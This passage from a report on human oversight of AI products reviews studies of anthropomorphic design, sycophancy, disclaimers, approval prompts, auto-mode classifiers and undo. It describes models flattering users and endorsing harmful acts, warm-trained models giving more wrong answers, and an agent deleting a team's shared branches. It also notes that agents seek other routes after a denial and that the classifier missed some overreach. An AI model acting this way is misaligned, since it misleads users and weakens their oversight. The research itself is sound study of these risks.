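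Chatbot makers also choose between words such as "assistant", "tool" and "companion". In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such descriptions on 470 American adults without specialist knowledge. Participants watched either no video or one of three videos, each up to five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how models learn from data. Participants then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, but they did affect feelings towards the models and trust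 in their outputs.

A follow-up with 604 people nine months later confirmed the result and added a factual question-answering task. Chen, Kim and colleagues found that in this task, the machine video made people less likely to rely on replies that contradicted themselves. This is useful because such replies deserve suspicion, but it helps only with errors that readers can detect from the text. The video's five minutes of explanation also convey far more than a product name does, though people see the name every time they open the product and saw the video only once.

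### First-person speech, persona, memory and warmth

A language model produces fluent conversation by default, and product teams often make it seem more human. In *Resisting Humanization*, Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen (2026) say that design choices such as first-person language, selectable personalities and calling internal processes "thinking" lead users to see intentions, emotions or understanding the system doesn't have. In their review of overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues say that follow-up questions and expressions of empathy influence how competent and trustworthy a model seems.

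These features create different expectations. If the pharmacy's chatbot writes "I've checked this for you", a customer may think somebody checked the answer against a source and would stand by it. If it writes "The 2019 leaflet lists this interaction", the customer can verify the claim. A persona also implies a role, so the name Dr Anna would suggest medical training even if every sentence the chatbot wrote were modest.

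Memory may be the most easily misunderstood human-like feature. If a chatbot greets a customer by name and mentions last month's prescription, the customer may reasonably assume that it also remembers the penicillin allergy they mentioned in spring. Whether it does depends on what the engineers chose to store and what the software retrieves for that question. Showing the customer which stored facts the chatbot used in an answer would correct a mistaken assumption when it matters.

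Warmth in an AI system's replies suggests care. If someone describes a worrying symptom and then stops replying, usually nobody will notice, but reading "I'm here for you" might lead them to expect that somebody would.

Timing and movement can also make a system seem human. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write with an AI system that suggested edits. One version waited until the writer asked, another made suggestions while the person wrote, and a third also displayed a cursor that moved through the text, highlighted words and typed replacements letter by letter, although the software could have inserted the text at once. Participants felt that the cursor helped them understand what the system was trying to do, but some also felt watched and judged. A visible cursor could help with oversight because people can follow an action as it happens, but a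 plainer signal of where the system is working might avoid the unease.

### How much a human-like manner changes trust

The largest experiment on these cues found less effect on trust than critics of human-like design tend to assume. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food with GPT-4o, which had been told not to claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like and 75% rated it as conscious. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Asking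 people about consciousness may therefore lead them to form an opinion they would not otherwise have had.

The researchers then varied these features for 2,400 people in six countries. Some got a chatbot with a human first name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, while others got a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. Separately, they made the chatbot either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task. The version with all the human-like features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the plainest version on a five-point scale. Ratings of its competence and intelligence did not change.

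Average trust was also practically the same for the most and least human-like versions of the chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured it with a game for real rewards, in which people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The data ruled out a difference of even a fifth of a standard deviation. People wrote more messages to the human-like version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Human-like features raised stated trust in Brazil, while in Japan the name, emoji and informal style lowered it when the chatbot wasn't also warm. These national results are tentative and need further research, because the study made many comparisons with only about 100 people per version in each country.

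Most of the researchers worked at Google Research, and Google sells chatbots, but they planned the sample in advance and their result on trust is statistically solid for short, low-stakes text conversations. They warn that medical advice or a personal crisis may be different. The game also didn't measure overreliance, since nobody had to decide whether to accept a wrong answer. Even the plainest version was GPT-4o holding a fluent conversation, so the experiment shows what a name, an emoji and a warmer tone add to a chatbot, but not how much trust the conversation itself creates.

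There is a good case for giving chatbots a human-like manner. In the first of these studies, 76% of participants said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. Conversation spares people from learning menus and commands, and it lets them explain a problem in the order it occurs to them. Longer conversations can be useful too. Someone embarrassed about a symptom may tell a patient-sounding chatbot a detail that changes the advice but that they would have left off a form. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) reviews evidence that cues such as friendly greetings and typing animations can improve usability and trust when they match what the system can do. When the cues suggest more intelligence than the system has, they backfire, and users may judge its mistakes more harshly than those of a plainer product. Matching the two is difficult for a product team because a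 chatbot's abilities vary from one question to the next, while its manner usually stays the same.

### Sycophancy

A system can please people through what it tells them as well as through its tone. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a large study of personal advice published in Science in March, examined how often models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

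The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for advice, where the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did, from a human rate of 39%;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on which users ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had decided that they had, where the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases;
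- 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, where the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

The study's headline finding is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans. This figure seems to be the average of the other three, which would make it a gap in percentage points, since a relative increase over the Reddit community's rate of zero would be meaningless. That rate was zero because of how the researchers selected the posts. Any one friend of the writer might well have taken their side, though Cheng and colleagues report that other human baselines gave similar results. The models very often endorsed users when they clearly took a side, but the rates leave out replies that didn't clearly affirm or reject the action. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice were clear enough to count.

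Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how an AI's endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who chatted with the sycophantic model felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends than those who chatted with the other model. In the first experiment with imagined dilemmas, the first difference was about twice as large and the second about three times as large. Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical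 reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better. They trusted the model's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. A product team that chose between versions of a chatbot by user trust or return rates would therefore pick the one that makes users worse at judging their own conduct.

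The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. So it is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 83 people prepared for an online discussion with a chatbot that shared their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view. Average trust was lowest for the opposing chatbot (4.56), and no higher for the agreeing one (5.17) than for the balanced one (5.49). If the same holds for personal advice, a team could give up flattery without losing its users' trust, so long as the chatbot presented the other person's side and didn't simply criticise the user. The two situations differ a good deal, however, and people may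 accept a balanced view of a political question more calmly than a balanced view of their own behaviour.

### When training for warmth changes the answers

One of the Science experiments, with 804 participants, varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. Each reply was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. The researchers conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect people from sycophancy.

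In that experiment the researchers held the content fixed. In a real product, a model writes the content and the tone together, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that changing the tone can also change the content (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Nature, April 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer while preserving its meaning and accuracy. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and two sizes of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

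The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question, as in a message from someone who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat.

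| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 points higher. The averages in the results are mostly below that range, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models and conditions. But even the averages matter for a health product, because worried people are the most likely to describe their feelings and offer their own theory.

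Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher checked several other explanations. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals, so the training had not broadly damaged their abilities. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the accuracy gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The strongest evidence that warmth was responsible came when they trained three of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models answered about as accurately as the originals or better. A team that ran only the standard tests before releasing a friendlier version would have seen almost nothing wrong.

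All five models date from 2024, and companies with larger budgets use more elaborate training that may avoid the problem. The researchers suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but did not test this. They measured the models' answers, not people's reactions, so the study doesn't show how many of the extra errors users would have believed. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, which shows that the problem can at least occur in a commercial product.

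These findings matter for the division of responsibility because warmth can be added at three points. Product teams write some of the text themselves, such as greetings and button labels, and can make it as friendly as they like without affecting any answer. They can also tell the model to be warm in the fixed instructions it receives with every question. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried this on three models and found a similar loss of accuracy, usually smaller and less consistent, although it reached 14 points for one model when users stated a wrong belief. Adding "be caring and supportive" to the instructions therefore calls for the same accuracy tests as a new model, though a designer may think of it as a matter of style. Training has the strongest effect, and the upstream developer usually does it. A team that rents a model can't undo that training, but it can measure how often the model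 agrees with users who are wrong, and compare models on that before choosing one.

### Where disclaimers go and when people see them

Teams often respond to misplaced trust by adding a notice, but whether anyone sees it depends partly on where it is placed. Users soon stop noticing a line under the text box, even though it stays in view, and only those who are already curious open a notice that requires a click. Users who accept terms on the first day have forgotten them by the time they ask about a dose in the third month. The wording determines whether people who do read a notice can act on it. "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it is less useful than "This leaflet is from 2019; ask the pharmacist before combining these medicines", which identifies the weak point and gives the next step.

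Some warnings are part of the model's reply, so they depend on its training. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, gave medical questions and images to successive generations of models and counted how many outputs included a medical disclaimer. For text questions, the share fell from 26.3% with models from 2022 to 0.97% with models from 2025. A pharmacy that relied on the model's warnings would have lost them through routine upgrades, without anyone on its team deciding to remove them. A notice that the team builds into the interface stays in place when the model changes.

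The Guardian reported in February 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, carried no disclaimer when users were first shown health advice. Users saw one only after clicking "Show more", and it appeared below the additional text in smaller, lighter type. Google replied that its summaries do encourage people to seek professional advice, often within the text itself. This reply is partly persuasive, since a sentence about when to see a doctor is easier to notice and use than a general notice at the bottom. But the model may leave that sentence out, and the standard notice was meant to cover those cases.

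Even a notice that people read may not change what they do. In the remaining Science experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people replies written by AI but told half of them that a person had written theirs. Those who believed the reply came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but sycophantic replies swayed them just as much as the others. Martin-Boyle and colleagues similarly found lower trust but unchanged reliance in their study of AI-written drafts. Telling people they are dealing with AI may be right for other reasons, such as honesty, but a team can't assume that it makes them more careful.

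A fixed notice also can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same beside both. Suppose it makes users of interface B, who accepted 72 of 80 right answers and 16 of 20 wrong ones, reject a tenth of the answers they would otherwise have accepted. On average, they would avoid 1.6 errors and lose 7.2 right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A notice works better if it leads people to check answers instead of merely doubting them, or if it appears only with the less reliable answers. Steyvers and colleagues' results on matching the wording to the model's own probability are consistent with this.

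Notices that a chatbot is not a person may work worst for the people who most need them. Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence, launched a chatbot called Little Window in 2017 to direct people to information on its website. Rossi and colleagues report that staff later read the chat logs and found that many distressed users believed they were talking to a person, despite a notice that they were not. Rossi and colleagues don't give the number of users or the exact wording of the notice, so we can't know whether a better one would have worked. Chayn took the chatbot offline in April 2020 without trying another wording.

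Five years later, the charity Chayn released Survivor AI, which uses a language model to help people write requests for the removal of intimate images published without their consent. The interface sets out the steps in advance and marks those that involve a language model, but it doesn't hold a conversation. Chayn still wants the tool to feel warm, so it uses calming colours.

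## How order, defaults and approval steps affect checking

Martin-Boyle and colleagues lowered people's trust in a language model without measurably changing how much of its drafts they kept. A product team can influence behaviour directly, by deciding when a person sees an AI system's output, what the software does if the person doesn't respond, and whether anyone can reverse the result. These decisions matter most for software agents, because an agent's output may itself be an action, such as deleting a folder or sending a message, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

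### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to think a case through instead of settling on the first answer that comes to mind. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their experiment is the basis for later studies of deliberate friction, which is when a team adds steps to make users stop and think.

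They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with few. A simulated AI system recommended swaps, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation at once, in one version with a confidence figure when the system was unsure. Others met one of three forcing designs:

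- they chose for themselves first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds;
- they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image;
- they saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI system | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main carbohydrate source found, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Main source found when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
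| Wrong advice about the source followed | – | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people followed wrong advice less often and found the right ingredient about three times as often. They still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI system.

Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, apparently because losses where the advice was good nearly offset gains where it was bad. The system was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so people who saw its advice at once must have been right on about (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72% of the meals where it was correct. For the forcing designs, the same calculation gives 67%. Friction therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points where the advice was good and raised it by 19 where it was bad. If these rough figures held for other systems, friction would raise total accuracy only when more than about one recommendation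 in five was wrong. With a more reliable system, a team would need another reason to add friction, such as that accepting a bad recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a team can't use the experiment to choose among them. However, they require different amounts of time and effort from users. Deciding first requires users to do the whole task themselves, and a fixed wait delays everyone by the same 30 seconds. A button takes one click and probably suits people who can often manage without help.

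Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the system was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A team that chose its interface by user satisfaction might therefore remove the friction that was helping people catch errors. The researchers worried that friction would mainly help people who enjoy demanding thinking. Only these people improved significantly at the harder task of identifying both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement when the system was wrong (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the rest). But both groups became much better at finding the main carbohydrate source, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the difference in benefit may be small.

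*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested what further measures add when people decide before seeing advice. Its 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or without its conclusion, which they had to work out from the argument. Half the advice in the logic task was right. The figures below cover the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

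| Logic questions | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlighting | Conclusion withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 10 | 27 | 14 | 21 |

Highlighting and withheld conclusions both led people to follow less advice, whether right or wrong, although the drop for right advice was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance, meaning following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

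The reminder was the exception, which is surprising because the same sentence appears whether the advice is right or wrong. It may have helped because it was an instruction to verify the information, and the screen showed everything people needed to verify a logic question. The result may also be due to chance, since it was the only significant improvement in twelve comparisons of this kind and the reminder brought no such improvement in the jar task. Nobody saw the reminder more than four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing it with longer use.

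In the jar task, withholding the conclusion nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their own first estimate, and many ignored the advice. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. The idea of withholding the conclusion comes partly from teaching, where students are supposed to work things out, and it suits them better than people who are short of time, such as a pharmacist with customers waiting.

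A team could instead let people choose when to slow down, but they may not know when they need to. Across all groups in the logic task, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected advice than after they made the right decision.

### What happens when people do nothing

Many users never respond to a message or open a settings page, so the default determines what happens to them. Suppose the pharmacy adds an agent that reorders repeat prescriptions. If each order waits for the customer's approval, someone who needs insulin could overlook the message and go without it. If orders go ahead unless the customer objects, someone whose doctor changed the dose last week may get the wrong one. Either outcome could be dangerous. The team might use different defaults for different medicines, or send unanswered orders to a pharmacist.

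Anthropic changed a default of this kind in August 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before doing either, so a user who walked away could return to unfinished work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans now start in auto mode, in which a classifier, a second AI system, reviews the agent's actions and lets them go ahead unless they look dangerous. Users who had set another default themselves kept it or were asked once whether to switch. The new setting therefore applied automatically to people who had never chosen one. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, although the data it had published covered only Claude Code.

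The old default was less cautious in use than it was designed to be. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same behaviour in 80 of 290 reports about agents and their users' files. These users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how often switching off approval leads to damage, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. But a very strict default may lead to less checking than a moderate one.

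*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission someone gives in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python script also covers a script that deletes files. Anthropic's auto mode sets such broad rules aside so that its classifier still reviews those commands.

### Where people find the evidence and the history

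Someone who wants to check an output needs something to check it against. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often people question a chatbot's answers in everyday use, and what information the answers gave them for doing so. They analysed 489,283 answers and the messages that users sent next, from two collections of real conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to provide for research. A language model classified the users' messages. In 368,644 cases, the user had responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support, such as a source, or disputed the answer.

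Almost a third of these answers (31.9%) appealed to research, experts, reports or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the method for detecting such appeals was right in only about two thirds of the cases that a person reviewed. The records may also have lost links that users saw. In the published data, 39.8% of answers from the search service Perplexity that had citation-like wording had no source. Even so, many users apparently read that evidence existed without getting a direct way to inspect it. They could ask the chatbot whether it was sure, but the answer would come from the same system that had made the claim.

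Conversation logs can't show how much people check. They don't record clicks on sources or searches in another window, so a user who read the original report and then continued the conversation counts as having accepted the answer. The analysis leaves out the last answer in every conversation because no message follows it, though that may well be the answer the person acted on. The logs also don't show whether users who disputed an answer were right. One person reviewed samples of the model's sorting and agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed. The 28.7% figure is therefore best read as the rate of visible questioning among people who kept talking, and it is compatible with the low rates of link-checking in experiments.

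Biswas and Lin also found that questioning was unevenly distributed. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned more than 70% of the answers they responded to. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because faulty code fails more visibly than faulty prose. The task and the stage of the conversation predicted a user's reaction slightly better than the features of the answer, though neither predicted it well. A team that studies only the wording of answers could therefore miss much of what leads people to question them.

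With software agents, people also need a record of what has already happened. An agent might ask permission to upload a report to a shared folder. The right answer depends on what the agent put into the report an hour earlier and who can open the folder, but the prompt may mention neither. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem that agents add to the familiar ones with permission screens. Each step can be harmless while the sequence leaks a confidential file. The team could show the two or three earlier actions that bear on the decision next to the approve button, since few people would leave the prompt to search a complete log on another page.

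Choosing those actions is a design task. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, the user researcher Victor Yocco describes an AI insurance agent that generated more than 50 log entries per claim. The team hid technical entries, such as server checks, and showed steps that affected the payout, such as comparing the repair estimate with a price guide. It also replaced a vague progress message with three specific ones about the photographs, the police report and the policy. Yocco writes that this restored users' confidence, but he gives no figures on whether they caught more wrong assessments. Progress messages describe what the agent is doing, but to correct a mistake, users also need to see what it found.

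### Why frequent approval prompts lose their effect

With an approval prompt, an agent's decision takes effect only if a person accepts it, and people nearly always do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's August announcement put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work.

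These rates alone don't show that people are careless. If two of 100 actions are harmful, a user who rejects exactly those two approves 98%, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. A user who approves 97% may have judged very well, not judged at all, or rejected three harmless actions. The higher rejection rate for plans is ambiguous too, since people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

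Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. A high rate of overridden warnings may mean that doctors have stopped reading them or that most of the warnings don't apply to their patients. To find out which, a hospital has to review whether individual overrides were justified.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that offers better evidence on approval prompts. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

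The decline fits the idea of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention with each request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe, because someone who has approved hundreds of routine actions is likely to approve the harmful one too. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' poor results, since about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in the session. The decline may also be partly due to who reached the fiftieth prompt. Testers who clicked fastest would have got there soonest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to present the dangerous command.

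The experiment may overstate how careless people are in real work. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it didn't test a redesigned prompt. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people are poor at catching dangerous commands with prompts of this kind, but it doesn't show how well they would do with better prompts.

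Experience, familiar appearance and work pressure all make a prompt easy to click through. If 98 of 100 actions are harmless, a user who approves without reading will nearly always be right, and every uneventful approval strengthens the habit. People also tend to accept a dialog that resembles ones they have seen before, according to research summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust, which makes it a bad reason for a product team to give the agent more freedom.

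Many prompts also give people too little information to make a decision. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, people had to approve commands without seeing what the commands would do to their files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in the script, which even an alert user can't tell from the name. A team that reduced the number of such prompts without improving their content would not fix this problem.

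### A hundred actions, two of them harmful

A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to ask for approval less often. An agent performs 100 actions in an afternoon, two of which would do harm. One deletes the only copy of a folder, and the other puts a wrong figure into a document with saved earlier versions. Ten of the actions, including the deletion, are irreversible. The product team can require approval for all 100 actions or only for those ten.

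The example uses the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers, taken as 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest. If a harmful action is equally likely to come at any point, the user has an 11% chance, on average, of refusing it. With only ten prompts, the chance stays at 17%. The last column shows a more hopeful case, in which users who get only ten prompts, with clear descriptions of the effects, spend 30 seconds on each instead of five and refuse half of the harmful actions. The 50% refusal rate in this case is an assumption.

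| | Prompts for all 100 actions | Prompts for 10 irreversible actions, quick look | Prompts for 10 irreversible actions, careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per prompt | 5 s | 5 s | 30 s |
| Total time | 8 min 20 s | 50 s | 5 min |
| Chance of saving the folder | 11% | 17% | 50% |
| Chance of stopping the wrong figure beforehand | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Cutting the number of prompts from 100 to ten saves seven and a half minutes but, by itself, does little for safety. The user becomes only six percentage points more likely to save the folder and can no longer stop the wrong figure before it goes in. On average, the user would stop 0.22 harmful actions with 100 prompts and 0.17 with ten, so 100 prompts would be slightly better if both harms were equally serious and permanent. Fewer prompts are clearly better only if people use some of the saved time to read the remaining ones and someone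 notices the wrong figure while the earlier version is still available.

The example also helps to explain why sensible people approve prompts without reading them. Reading all 100 prompts for 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, or 25 minutes for each of the two harmful actions. Reading ten prompts at the same pace takes five minutes and covers the one irreversible harmful action. Users may reasonably spend five minutes to protect a folder but not 25 minutes to catch a typing error.

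Yocco recommends a preview and explicit permission for serious irreversible actions, and a notification with an undo button for serious reversible ones. This depends on classifying actions correctly, which is hard. His own table lists sending a draft to a client as reversible and archiving an email as irreversible. Yet most people can restore an archived email with a click, and they can't take back a draft that a client has read. Circumstances also matter, since deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup. A team therefore has to classify actions by their effects in the user's situation, not just by the name of the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would also help people decide which prompts to spend time on.

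### Previews, stop buttons and undo

A product can show people the result of an action in advance instead of asking for permission command by command. For example, it can display the old and new text of a document side by side before changing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that such previews and written plans give users the most information, but that products usually reserve them for file edits and whole plans. Users are far more commonly asked to approve single commands, and then they often see only one line of code.

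Anthropic's incident log includes a case that a preview might have prevented. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a project's code, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only those on their own computer. A list headed "These branches will disappear for the whole team" would have exposed the misunderstanding to any reader, even one who couldn't interpret the command. Reading such a list takes longer than glancing at a command, so previews best suit actions with large effects and users who know the subject better than they know the software.

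Approving a plan takes one longer pause at the beginning and few or none afterwards. This matches the way many people already divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read transcripts of about 400,000 sessions, and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only about 20% of those on how to do it. An accountant who can't read code may still see that a plan for a monthly report leaves out late invoices. But a sound plan can still be carried out in a harmful way. The user who asked for a clean-up of old branches would probably have approved a plan worded the same way.

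If someone is already watching the system, a stop button takes none of their time until they need it. More experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision. In February 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted it also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have learned when to step in. They may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and people who had bad experiences early may have stopped using it.

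A stop button is of little use to someone who has left the room, and longer unattended sessions encourage people to leave. It also can't reverse what the agent has already done, and an interruption halfway through moving files may leave some in each place. Refusing a single action may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal, since according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are built to look for another way when a user denies permission. That is helpful if the user objected to the method but not if they objected to the goal. A stop control should therefore let people say which they object to, or at least halt the whole task until they have explained.

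With undo, users spend time only on actions that turn out badly. This suits drafting, coding and other work in which people try things out, as well as beginners who can't judge a command but can see that the result looks wrong. Claude Code allows edits inside a project's folder without a prompt or a classifier check, since programmers can review them in the project's version history. However, undo protects people only if they notice the error in time and can find the right step to reverse. An undo button that disappears after ten seconds would not help a user who discovers a wrong figure the next morning. Undo also can't recover a payment that the recipient has withdrawn or make a password secret again after a stranger has read it.

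Teams can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. One method is a sandbox, a closed environment in which commands can't affect the rest of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. A sandbox takes work to set up because each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that require the internet or other parts of the computer break the isolation. Sandboxing suits organisations with technical staff better than people working alone.

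Automated review takes almost none of the user's time and, unlike a sandbox, needs little setup. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted something, such as an earlier instruction that sounded like permission, as the user's consent.

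Such a mistake is difficult for users to see because the product shows them no prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making people choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over. Whether it is worth replacing the prompts with a reviewer depends on how carefully the person would otherwise have checked. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems in person.

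## Monitoring and correction after release

A preview or an undo button can help a user catch an error in the answer they are reading, but it doesn't help customers who already received the same wrong answer, and the product team may not know about the error. Some faults also begin only after release, for example when a leaflet goes out of date or customers start asking about a medicine the system wasn't tested on. Since each user sees only their own answers, only someone who can look across many users' answers will notice that a system has become less reliable.

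### From a wrong answer to a repair

For the pharmacy's chatbot, this work could consist of seven steps:

1. Pharmacists and the product team decide what counts as an error. A wrong dose obviously does, but they also have to decide about a correct answer that leaves out an interaction.
2. Engineers record each answer, the versions of the model, instructions and leaflet behind it, and what the customer did next.
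3. Pharmacists check a random sample of answers against the current leaflets.
4. The team sets the number of errors at which it will act.
5. When the count reaches that number, an alert goes to a named person with the authority to switch the chatbot off.
6. That person withdraws the faulty version, or the team repairs it.
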